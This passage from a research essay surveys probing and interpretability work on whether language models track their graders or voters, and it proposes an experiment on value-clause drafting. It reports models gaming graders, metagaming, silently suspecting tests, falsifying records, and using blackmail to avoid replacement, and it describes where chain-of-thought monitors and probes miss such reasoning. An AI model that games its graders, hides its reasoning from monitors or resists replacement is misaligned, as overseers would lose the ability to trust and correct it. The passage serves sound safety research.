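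The leak between training and test data would be easy to repeat with value proposals. If the drafting model writes five clauses for each panel, and four go into the training set and the fifth into the test set, the probe can recognise the panel from the clauses it was trained on. All the clauses for one panel have to go into the same set.

### Probes for persuasion

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on conversations in which one party tries to persuade the other. One probe predicted whether the listener had been persuaded. Five others predicted whether the listener was high or low on each of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. Another predicted whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

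They generated training data by having GPT-4o play both sides of short arguments on topics such as remote work or neighbourhood rules, with instructions that fixed the outcome in advance. About 100 conversations per class were enough. They ran the transcripts through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and fitted the probes to its activations at layer 26. They tested the probes on two existing datasets. DailyPersuasion contains dialogues between GPT-powered agents, and PersuasionForGood contains conversations in which one person asks another to donate to Save the Children.

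On the machine-written dialogues, the outcome probe classified 95% of conversations correctly, with or without the last turn. Most of these conversations end in success, so always predicting "persuaded" would also have scored well, but on a balanced set of 186 the probe's AUROC was perfect by the second-last turn. On the human conversations, the probe worked best around turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people tend to announce whether they will give, and got worse as they said goodbye. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the failed conversations in both test sets to even out the numbers. If machine-written refusals are blunter than human ones, the test was easier for every method than it would have been with only human refusals.

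Examples suggest that the outcome probe depends heavily on the listener's surface wording. "Have a nice day!" raised its score after a flat refusal, and deleting a single "No" or "Not" from a refusal changed the score substantially.

The personality probes come closest in the study to testing how a model represents ratifiers, but their results are the weakest. No method was best on every trait. The probes did slightly better than prompting a model on extraversion and worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Very low agreeableness scores or very high neuroticism scores in turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who later refused to donate, with few false alarms, but the opposite scores did not reliably identify donors.

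The correct labels for the persuader's strategy were unclear. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on them with a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore measured how closely the probe's overall mix of strategies matched that of GPT-4.1-Nano. The probe's mix was closer than the mix from Llama's answers when they asked it directly, but this shows only agreement with another model, not that the probe was right. People would probably disagree in the same way about whether "unfair share" appeals to the panel's feelings or gives it a reason.

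Prompting was the only text-based comparison, and in predicting the outcome it peaked at nearly the same level as the probe, at about the same turns. The probe's clear advantage was speed. That is a good reason to use it for analysing thousands of conversations, but finding out what isn't visible in a draft's text requires a probe that outperforms methods that use only the text.

Llama also did none of the persuading, and only read transcripts that people or GPT models had produced. Jaipersaud and colleagues used stored conversations for convenience, but they expect their probes to be most useful on a model while it is persuading someone. The study therefore supports the idea that a drafting model could represent a panel's mood when it reads the panel's opinions. It gives no evidence that a model writing a pitch represents that pitch as an attempt to persuade. The outcome probe would have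 especially little information to use, because it relies on the listener's replies and a panel doesn't reply while the model is drafting.

### What models represent about their users

A model talking with a user is closer to the drafting model's position than one reading other people's transcripts. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) fitted probes to what three open models believed about their users, then steered the models along the resulting directions. For a group of attributes related to AI safety, steering reversed the belief 83% of the time on average, and random directions of the same size reversed it significantly less often. Researchers would have to check each drafting model separately, because the results varied between models. For the belief about how complex the user's reasoning was, steering succeeded every time in Llama-3.1-8B but only 55% of the time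 in Qwen3-8B.

Such readings could be useful to the ratifiers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dashboard, built by Chen and colleagues in 2024, that uses linear probes to show people a chatbot's internal representation of their age, gender, education and social status in real time. Users could change these settings, and seeing them helped people expose biased behaviour. Before voting, a panel might want to know whether the drafting model represents its members as, for example, anxious or poorly educated.

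Age and education, however, are simpler attributes than what five people would accept in a clause about later generations. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gets a little closer, finding that six models represented what the sender of a message was trying to achieve, even when the sender never stated it. A control for the message's emotional tone suggested that the probe was detecting intent rather than warmth. But three of the six models failed to act on the intent by default, which again shows that information can be present in a model without influencing what it does.

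### Reading what the model itself prefers

To tell whether a draft sacrifices merit for approval, researchers also need to measure what the model rates highly when nobody is voting. Gilg and colleagues, whose probe's ratings of harmful and harmless tasks reversed under an evil persona, come closest to measuring this. Their tests are more thorough than those in most probing work.

The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let the model choose which to do. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that ranged from maths problems to harmful requests. From these choices, the researchers calculated a *utility* for each task, a single number that best accounts for which tasks the model chose over others. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the utility from the model's activations at the end of the task's prompt. For Gemma, the predictions correlated with the calculated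 utilities at 0.867 on new tasks and 0.834 on tasks from a topic excluded from the probe's training data. For Qwen, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.872.

A probe could get such numbers just by detecting the kind of task. If a model tends to choose story-writing tasks, the task type alone predicts its choices quite well. The researchers therefore fitted a second probe, with the same targets, to a *text encoder*, a separate program that turns text into numbers and plays no part in the model's choices. The probes on the models' own activations did better than this second probe, and the gap widened on unfamiliar topics.

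The probe and the encoder differed more sharply under the evil persona. Gemma's probe went from scoring answers to harmful requests 4.52 points below answers to harmless ones to scoring them 1.15 points above. The encoder's gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01 but never reversed. The encoder did reverse its scores for true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie, so the difference was not due to a weak baseline. On Qwen, the probe's gap narrowed but did not reverse.

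Another of their tests could be adapted almost directly to vary a panel. The researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated or bored by some subject. The tasks stayed the same. When the researchers compared the two versions, the probe ranked the task about that subject first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. If a probe can detect a one-sentence change to the model's own tastes, it may well detect a similar change to the panel's.

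The causal results are harder to interpret. Steering along the preference direction controlled Gemma's choices, but Gemma still made the same choice 98 to 99% of the time when the researchers removed that direction, and removing a random direction disrupted its choices more. The model can apparently make its choices through other directions. So a developer who removes a drafting model's approval direction and gets the same clause cannot conclude that approval played no part. The probe predicted utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering hardly moved Qwen's choices (a swing of 0.06, against 0.94 on Gemma).

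Training can also make an existing probe stop working. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to take on a sadistic persona, a probe fitted to the original model was useless on the new one, with a correlation of −0.10. Milder character training on a small Llama model hurt probe performance less. If many rounds of training on panel votes have changed a drafting model, researchers can't assume that a probe they fitted beforehand still works.

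Wanting to do a task is different from judging a clause to be good. The preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, so it may track something as broad as the shared axis for "pleasant" and "true" that Lu and colleagues described. It might show how good the model judges a clause to be, but researchers would first have to refit it to judgements of clauses.

### Reading the model before it writes

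A probe that responds once the words "unfair share" are in the draft may be responding to the words themselves. Taking the reading before the first word is written would avoid this. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) sets out the basic test of whether activations at the end of the prompt predict some overall property of the response. *LARFT* (2026) found that, at the first token of the response, layers from about layer 10 onward already carried information about how long the response would be.

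Probes may not be able to predict exact wording far in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the words that three models were about to write in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. A researcher should therefore try to predict whether a clause will be reassuring or plain, rather than its exact words. We don't know whether a model settles on a persuasive strategy as early as it settles on a length, and length is surely easier to detect.

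A model that reads the same prompt twice computes the same activations at the end of it, and its drafts differ only because it picks words partly at random. A probe on those activations can therefore predict how often a soothing phrase will appear across drafts, but not which drafts will contain one. If 14 of 20 drafts for an anxious panel contain a soothing phrase and 3 of 20 do for a relaxed one, the probe's targets should be 0.70 and 0.15.

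### A pair of probes for the drafting model

These pieces suggest an experiment on value proposals. It is a proposal only, and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose researchers choose 40 topics and 30 panels, and represent each panel by its members' written opinions. The drafting model writes 20 clauses for each pairing of topic and panel. Real panels vote on a sample of these clauses, and their votes become the labels for an *approval probe*. For a *merit probe*, the model rates the same clauses several times in its ordinary assistant role, with no panel in the prompt, and outside experts rate them separately. The researchers fit both probes to the model's activations as it reads a clause with the panel's opinions in the prompt. They also fit an early probe to predict, from the prompt alone, how often the drafts will contain reassurance.

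Most of the work lies in deciding what to vary:

| What changes | What stays the same | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the panel is worried | Topic, length, the word "bills" | A probe that reads vocabulary |
| Whether the panel has a vote | The panel's opinions | A probe that reads opinions in general, not those of ratifiers |
| The topic | The panel | A probe that works for one subject only |
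| The drafting instructions | Topic and panel | A probe tied to one role |

The last row matters because preferences shifted with personas. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on 2,000 tasks from one persona, its predictions for other personas correlated at 0.49 with the real utilities. Spreading the same number of tasks over four personas raised the correlation to 0.71. Fitting the merit probe across several drafting roles should make it less likely to fail when the model adopts a new one. The researchers should also test both probes on panels and topics absent from the training data, since probes often fail outside the setting they were fitted in.

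The training set needs many clauses on which panels and experts disagreed, to keep the merit probe from becoming a human simulator. These clauses penalise a probe that has learned to predict what the panel likes, but not one that has learned to predict what the experts like. For questions about people not yet born, it is unclear whose verdict would be better.

The researchers would then look for clauses that the approval probe scores high and the merit probe scores low. This sounds straightforward, but most of the gaps may be noise. Put true merit and true approval on a common scale with variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them across clauses. Suppose that each probe's reading is the true value plus an independent error, and correlates with the true value at $r$. Each error then has a variance of $1/r^2 - 1$, and the share of the variation in the gap that comes from error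 is

$$\frac{1/r^2 - 1}{(1/r^2 - 1) + (1 - \rho)}.$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.867, as good as the Gemma preference probe, and $\rho$ is 0.8, as it might be for a sensible panel on ordinary topics. About 62% of the variation in the gaps is then error, so the clauses with the largest gaps would mostly be ones where a probe was wrong. If the researchers choose topics on which panels often err, so that $\rho$ falls to 0.3, error's share drops to about 32%. They should therefore concentrate on hard topics and have experts check the clauses with the largest gaps.

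A steering test should follow. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while the model still agreed with correct factual statements more than 70% of the time. The two kinds of agreement occupied distinct parts of the activation space, but the steering direction overlapped both almost equally instead of lying along the sycophantic part, as one would expect. Weakening the approval direction in a drafting model might likewise remove the soothing phrases and leave the substance alone. That result would be useful, but the angle between the approval and merit directions may not explain it.

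The most useful comparison is between panels that have a vote and panels that don't. Suppose the drafting model picks clauses that score high on the approval probe and low on the merit probe much more often for voting panels, experts agree that these clauses are worse, and weakening the approval direction removes the difference between panels. That would be good evidence of ratifier exploitation, and much better evidence than either probe could give alone.

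Researchers should train the text classifier before doing any of this, because it takes less work. If it predicts the votes and the merit ratings as well as the probes do, there is much less reason to read the activations. Ratifiers could then use the classifier on any draft, including one that somebody selected from sixteen, a step that happens outside the model.

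## Do models track their graders without saying so?

The experiment with voting and non-voting panels is still a proposal. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have looked for signs that their models track whatever will score their work. Those models were mostly writing code or taking safety tests, and their graders were mostly programs or other models rather than people.

### What models write about their graders

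Recent models usually write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading it is the easiest way to find out whether a model is thinking about its grader. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the chains of thought of OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of its training. It uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the model's prompt.

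Metagaming is broader than *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that obeys a rule because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it has not considered whether it is being tested. The model can also be wrong about its grader. For example, it might realise that a test concerns safety but wrongly conclude that following every instruction earns the reward.

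The definition of metagaming excludes cases where the scenario contains all the available information about the feedback. A drafting model that thinks about the panel described in its prompt is therefore not metagaming, but it would be metagaming if it thought about a reward model that imitates earlier panels' votes, or about what the developer does with losing drafts.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked o3 through reinforcement learning, in which a grader's scores shape the model, before any safety training. On safety tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no safety tests. Such remarks stayed at zero on engineering tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. In a test that gives the model a motive to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning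 hardly changed, so the increase wasn't simply a result of longer reasoning.

One comparison suggests that incentives affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. The researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation. In one version, a score above some threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, a score below that threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation grew over training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. A drafting model might likewise think about its graders mainly when a good clause and a popular one differ.

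More metagaming didn't necessarily mean worse behaviour. In a test where the model reports its own private answers to a safety board, it reasoned increasingly about oversight and reward during training, but its misconduct rate was high throughout and ended close to where it started.

The researchers noticed only after extensive manual reading that terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" had increasingly come to mean oversight from outside the scenario. A monitor that searched a drafting model's reasoning for "panel" and "vote" could similarly miss references to graders that used other words.

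Safety training had mixed effects. In a test built around an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%, between the end of this reinforcement learning and the released model. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the record-keeping test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%.

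Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two possible explanations for the apparent success in the record-keeping result. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still reason about oversight and have learned not to write that reasoning down. Reading the chain of thought can't show which is correct. The same problem applies to the low rates they found in ordinary use, about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from OpenAI's internal coding tool and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT.

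### Turning activations into text

If a model thinks about its grader without writing about it, its activations may still contain some trace of that. A probe could detect the trace, but only if the probe's designer chose to look for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool that doesn't require choosing in advance what to look for. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns an activation into a few short passages of English.

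An NLA consists of two language models. The *activation verbaliser* starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation $h$ in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description $z$ of it. The *activation reconstructor* is a copy of the same model, cut off at the layer that $h$ came from. It sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training aims to make the average error

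$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary curve-fitting. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average error of always guessing the mean activation}}.$$

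Their NLAs' descriptions capture 60 to 80% of the variation between activations. The rest could include what a ratifier would most like to know.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by another of Anthropic's Claude models, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, since the verbaliser first learns to describe activations from another model's guesses. A private code does not seem to have developed afterwards, because paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

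False details are a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA might name a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such errors are common, and further training didn't make them rarer. Claims about a passage's general theme are more reliable than claims about its details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model had read, and there is no such reference for checking claims about what the model is trying to do.

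NLAs have nevertheless produced leads that other evidence confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In all five transcripts that the researchers analysed, each involving a different language, the NLA descriptions referred to the user as a probable native speaker of that language long before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. The case resembles drafting in that the model represented its reader in a way it didn't state, and this apparently shaped what it wrote.

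Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether what a model believes about its *reward* affects what it does. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number when that line was absent, but almost always gave an even number when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions did mention the reward, and also suggested that the model suspected a safety test and was weighing whether to give an odd or an even number.

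The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and ran both versions through the reconstructor. This gave them a direction for steering,

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}}),$$

which they added to the activations at a single token of the system prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random direction. Since the edit never mentioned odd numbers, the steering probably worked by changing what the model represented as rewarded, rather than by making odd numbers more likely directly.

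This is a small-scale version of the override claim, in which a user's request conflicts with a grader's reward. The behaviour is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered it and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Suspecting a test in silence

The study used NLAs mainly to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Opus's responses, had the NLA describe the activation at each, and used another model to classify whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the classifications on 97%.

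This any-of-50 rule can miss a brief thought. If descriptions that mention a test would appear at a share $s$ of the tokens, and the sampled tokens are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - s)^{50}.$$

That is 92% when $s$ is 5%, but only 22% when $s$ is 0.5%. The rule would also flag about 40% of innocent transcripts if the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at 1% of tokens.

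The false alarm rate seems to have been much lower than that. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In ten of 16 sets of test questions, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts in only one set, a scenario in which it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. In that set, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model voiced suspicion, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage where it did so.

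Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the readings changed too. They steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness on six tests, and the readings rose and fell accordingly on all six. They also had Claude rewrite test questions to look like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to know what it was. Across eleven tests, the readings fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

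These checks support comparisons between conditions, but they don't turn the readings into probabilities. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. A developer could compare how often a drafting model's activations refer to winning votes before and after training, but couldn't infer the model's weight on approval, $w$, from the result.

Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test may not reveal what it thought at the time. The model can reason about the whole transcript when it answers, so it may notice clues it missed earlier, and it may not answer honestly. The verbaliser gets only one activation, which limits how much it can work out after the fact. But it is also a language model, and it might add a plausible inference of its own. If an activation contains a lot of information about an anxious panel, the verbaliser could write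 "trying to reassure voters" even if the model had no such aim.

### Grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5

A model can suspect that it is being tested without trying to please the grader. Anthropic studied attempts to please the grader more directly in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. (A system card describes a model's testing and accompanies its release.) During training, Anthropic had noticed that the model sometimes seemed aware of how its work would be scored.

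The study covers coding tasks from the model's own training. Anthropic sorted these into groups with a high and a low risk of "grader hacking", which means exploiting a grader model to get a higher reward. For each transcript, researchers again took 50 random tokens from the model's text and had an NLA describe them, and a judge marked the descriptions that referred to grading. A Claude model then used those descriptions, the text around them, and a summary of the transcript and training task to decide whether the transcript showed unspoken *grader awareness*, and whether that awareness was *nominal* or *exploitative*.

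Awareness of a grader is nominal if the model represents only that a grader exists, and exploitative if the model considers how the grader will interpret the model's actions. Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's words. Both types were considerably more common in the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there.

The second pass should catch some of the details the NLA made up, because the judge can compare a description with the transcript. But if the summary makes clear that a model will grade the style of the work, the judge may be more likely to see exploitation. Giving a second judge the same descriptions without the summary would show how much this matters.

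Anthropic used linear probes as a further check. Researchers took the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and compared its activations with those from longer versions. One version added that this was a training episode, others that a grader would score the code's correctness or style, and the last that the code used a style that exploits an AI judge. Each difference gave a direction $v$. They then measured how closely each of the same 50 activations pointed along it, after subtracting the average activation $\bar h$:

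$$\frac{(h - \bar h)\cdot v}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The probe readings were higher in the high-risk tasks than in the low-risk ones. That alone is weak support, because the two groups of tasks differ in other ways that a probe could pick up. Within the high-risk tasks, transcripts that the NLA method had flagged also scored higher on the probes, which is better evidence. A linear probe can't generate a false explanation as a language model can, so the agreement makes it less likely that the NLA's output was entirely made up.

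Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not find grader awareness. Anthropic suggests that the SAEs may have had no feature for it, or that the feature-labelling method missed it, probably because the concept is a complex one built from simpler parts. The concept of what a panel will think of a particular sentence seems at least as complex. An SAE might well have a feature for household bills and another for reassurance without having one for reassuring a panel about bills to win its vote. Finding no SAE features about ratifiers in a drafting model would therefore be poor evidence that it wasn't modelling them.

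Anthropic also compared versions of the model saved at different points in training and found that nominal and exploitative awareness both increased in the high-risk tasks, with nominal awareness increasing more. A monitor that read only the chain of thought, looking for references to nonexistent instructions, also found an increase but flagged far fewer transcripts than the NLA did. This fits the pattern in o3 and suggests that text alone shows only part of this awareness.

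Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differs from the final Mythos 5 in ways that could significantly change the results. The company says it didn't change training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness, but it isn't confident that the trend during training fully represents the final model.

### Suppressing the awareness

These results show that grader awareness is present and is associated with certain tasks. To test whether it influences the model's behaviour, Anthropic steered against it using three directions, again built from pairs of short prompts. One direction contrasted plain coding with coding for a grade, and the other two contrasted plain coding with coding that exploits an AI judge. As a control, the researchers built a direction from a sentence about a train arriving and one about it leaving. They kept the steering weak enough that the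 model's writing barely got worse.

They then counted three habits in how the model presents its work on high-risk tasks:

- It describes minor decisions as judgement calls.
- It advertises its own good conduct, which Anthropic calls "virtue signaling".
- It announces that it has followed the user's instructions.

All three became less common. The part of the reward that depends on the model's behaviour also fell, most sharply with the most narrowly targeted direction. Representing the grader therefore seems likely to have led the model to write things the grader liked. The overall content of its solutions and its approach to the programming appeared mostly unaffected, though Anthropic did not measure either.

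Steering results like this need good controls. A related experiment in the same system card suppressed three directions linked to evaluation awareness in 200 test scenarios. Suppressing one of them clearly reduced the model's remarks about tests and increased its misconduct. But some of the meaningless control directions changed the rate of misconduct by a comparable amount, so the increase may be partly due to the steering itself.

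Anthropic then found little grader awareness in transcripts of its own staff using the model for real work. The model apparently responds to something specific to training. To find out what, the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became rarer and the reward fell, as they had under steering, but grader awareness as measured by the NLA dropped only modestly. Something else in the training prompts must also have contributed to the habits.

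Suppressing a drafting model's internal representation of the panel might likewise remove only some of its soothing phrases and leave the ones it writes regardless of who is judging.

Anthropic does not think these results raise concerns about the model's alignment. It considers the habits superficial and not obviously desirable, and it saw no striking increase in bad behaviour when it suppressed the awareness. But it thinks too much grader awareness could affect how training carries over to real use, and it recommends monitoring it. The experiment does not show whether a model that learns to satisfy graders this way becomes more willing to exploit rules in general. Anthropic says that testing this would require steering *towards* grader awareness and looking for an increase in exploitative behaviour.

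Later Claude models say more often that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more spoken evaluation awareness than in earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. But these remarks are about tests, so they are weak evidence of how often the models silently consider what a grader wants. Even different measures of evaluation awareness agreed only weakly in Mythos 5.

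### What changes when the judges are people

The graders in the high-risk coding tasks were models, but the Mythos 5 system card includes one example that involves a person. A writer who was furious about the model's drafting errors sent it abusive messages. In its visible reasoning, the model called the criticism legitimate. In the NLA descriptions of the same passage, the user was manipulative and abusive, and the assistant was giving in to pressure. None of that vocabulary appeared in the conversation. If those descriptions are accurate, a model can have a negative view of someone it is trying to satisfy without showing it. This is only one transcript, though, and NLAs are known to produce false descriptions.

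In a coding task, the prompt doesn't mention the grader, so any sign of the grader in the model's activations is informative. A drafting model's prompt contains the panel's opinions, so signs that the model is merely aware of the panel would appear in nearly every draft and wouldn't be evidence that it was seeking approval.

Exploitative awareness would need a narrower definition. Suppose that an NLA produced these three descriptions while the model was writing the clause about later generations (they are invented):

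1. "Members are worried about household bills."
2. "Readers may think this makes them pay for everything, so clarify that it doesn't."
3. "A phrase that sounds fair will reassure them without committing to anything."

The first is nominal. The second and third both involve thinking about how the judges will interpret the clause, so Anthropic's definition would count both as exploitative. But the second describes what a conscientious drafter does, and only the third describes ratifier exploitation. A judging model could easily tell them apart when the descriptions are this explicit. If the NLA produced only "reassuring phrase about fairness", the judging model would have to decide whether "unfair share" is empty, and the NLA's output would add nothing to the dispute about the clause's merit.

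An NLA produces about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so reading descriptions of every token in a long coding session is impractical. Researchers have to sample, and a random sample can miss a brief thought. The clause in the invented case has only 28 words, so they could describe every token and look for themes that recur from one token to the next. The model's reasoning before the clause might be much longer, in which case they would still have to sample it.

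How the votes reach the model also affects how far the coding results apply. If a few panels vote on a few hundred clauses, the model gets far less practice at satisfying them than a coding model gets with an automated grader. Developers would probably make up the difference with a reward model that imitates the panels, which would make drafting much more like Anthropic's high-risk tasks. The model might learn to track the reward model rather than the people. If the reward model scores long clauses too highly, for example, the drafts could grow longer even though no real panel wants that. One warning sign would be NLA descriptions that mention an AI judge's preferences when the prompt describes only human panellists.

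A natural comparison is harder to find for a model that drafts value proposals. Anthropic could compare training, where a grader scores the work, with ordinary use, where none does. A drafting model still faces the panel in ordinary use, because its drafts are written to be voted on. The closest substitute is a comparison with a panel that doesn't vote.

The most important difference is that style is harder to separate from substance in a value clause than in code. In a coding task, steering could remove a remark about having followed instructions and leave the program much as it was. A value clause consists entirely of words, and the coding model's three habits all have respectable-looking counterparts in it. A drafter can call a hard question a matter of judgement, refer to fairness and dignity, or note that the clause reflects what the panel asked for. Any of these might be a real commitment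 or might only help the clause to pass, so Anthropic's finding that the effects were mostly stylistic is less reassuring for drafting than for code.

One way to tell is to test how the wording affects the AI adviser that is supposed to follow the clause. Researchers could suppress the drafting model's representation of the panel, collect the clause it then writes, and give the adviser both that version and the original. Suppose the versions differ only in the phrase about an unfair share, and the adviser makes the same recommendation under both in 200 varied cases. The phrase then probably changes the recommendation in fewer than 1.5% of similar cases. If panels still approve the version with the phrase much more often, they are responding to words that make almost no difference to what the adviser does. Some members may want the constitution to say that today's families matter even if this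 doesn't affect the adviser, but they should be told before they vote that the phrase has little effect.

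## Does a model act differently when its beliefs about its judges change?

Anthropic's researchers had to find directions in a model's activations that represented grading before they could steer it against grader awareness, and pushing on those directions may have affected other things too. Another kind of experiment leaves the model aware of its judge and changes what it believes the judge likes. Suppose the drafting model writes "unfair share" because it expects the panel to want reassurance. A copy that believes panels dislike reassurance should then drop the phrase. If the copy keeps it, the phrase probably has some other cause.

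A probe or an NLA can show that a belief about the panel is present while the model writes. Changing the belief shows whether it also affects the draft. This test doesn't require reading activations, so it can also be used to check the methods that do.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports the most developed version of this test. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. High scores alone don't meet this definition. For example, a program that learned to drive a boat in circles, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, was not reward-seeking because it had no representation of a grader. The definition applies to a model on a particular kind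 of task, so the same model could be reward-seeking when it writes code but not when it drafts principles.

### Why not just tell the model?

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt. The team did this by adding a note to coding tasks saying that the grader rewards one style and another authority prefers the opposite. When they also told the model to serve one authority above all others, the style of its code reliably showed which one, so the test can detect whom a model is serving. Without that instruction, both an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 leaned towards the style the grader rewards.

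But the lean was hard to interpret. Models often ignored the note unless they were also told to think about it, and the size of the lean depended on where the note appeared in the prompt. In a few transcripts, a model decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and chose the other side, sometimes because it thought the real graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that prompting can detect reward-seeking but can't measure how much there is. One of their reasons is that the prompted lean did not grow over o3's training, although they expected reward-seeking to grow and their other method found that it did. This reason is partly circular, because if a method is trusted only when it finds an increase, its finding one is weak evidence that reward-seeking grew. Their other reasons are better. Models sometimes recognise the test, and the late version of o3 was generally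 worse at following instructions in the prompt, which would shrink its lean whatever it was trying to achieve.

### Planting a belief

The alternative is *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on invented documents until it treats their contents as fact. The team chose three questions of Python style that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a one-line list comprehension or a longer for-loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to write code that catches errors and continues or code that stops at the first error.

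For each preference, the researchers described a fictional world in which some authority held it. A language model split the description into facts and expanded these into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. One document is a transcript of a company meeting in which a speaker explains that OpenAI's chief executive regards double quotation marks as a matter of core values. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict each next word of the documents, the same way it had first been trained on ordinary text.

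The documents are meant to describe what somebody wants without showing an AI system obeying that preference, leaving the response up to the model. If they did show one, the model might copy that system, and its new coding style wouldn't show how it responds to graders.

Earlier research gives some reason to think this produces something like a belief. Models applied facts planted this way to loosely related tasks and kept asserting them under hostile questioning, and their internal representations of these facts resembled those of real ones.

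### Why the grader needs a rival

Planting a single belief isn't enough to show whom a model is trying to please. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions and begins to write more of them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too and want to please the users. The researchers call this kind of inference *belief transfer*, and it ruined their first experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to plant the belief that an EU regulation required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Its code changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

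Their solution is to give the grader a rival that wants the opposite. The rival is the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little to a coding model, EU law. They train two copies of the same model. In one copy's documents the grader $G$ wants feature $f$ and the rival authority $D$ wants its opposite, written $\neg f$. In the other copy's documents the wishes are swapped. This is *Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning*, or contrastive SDF. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, call the difference between the copies the *grader gap*:

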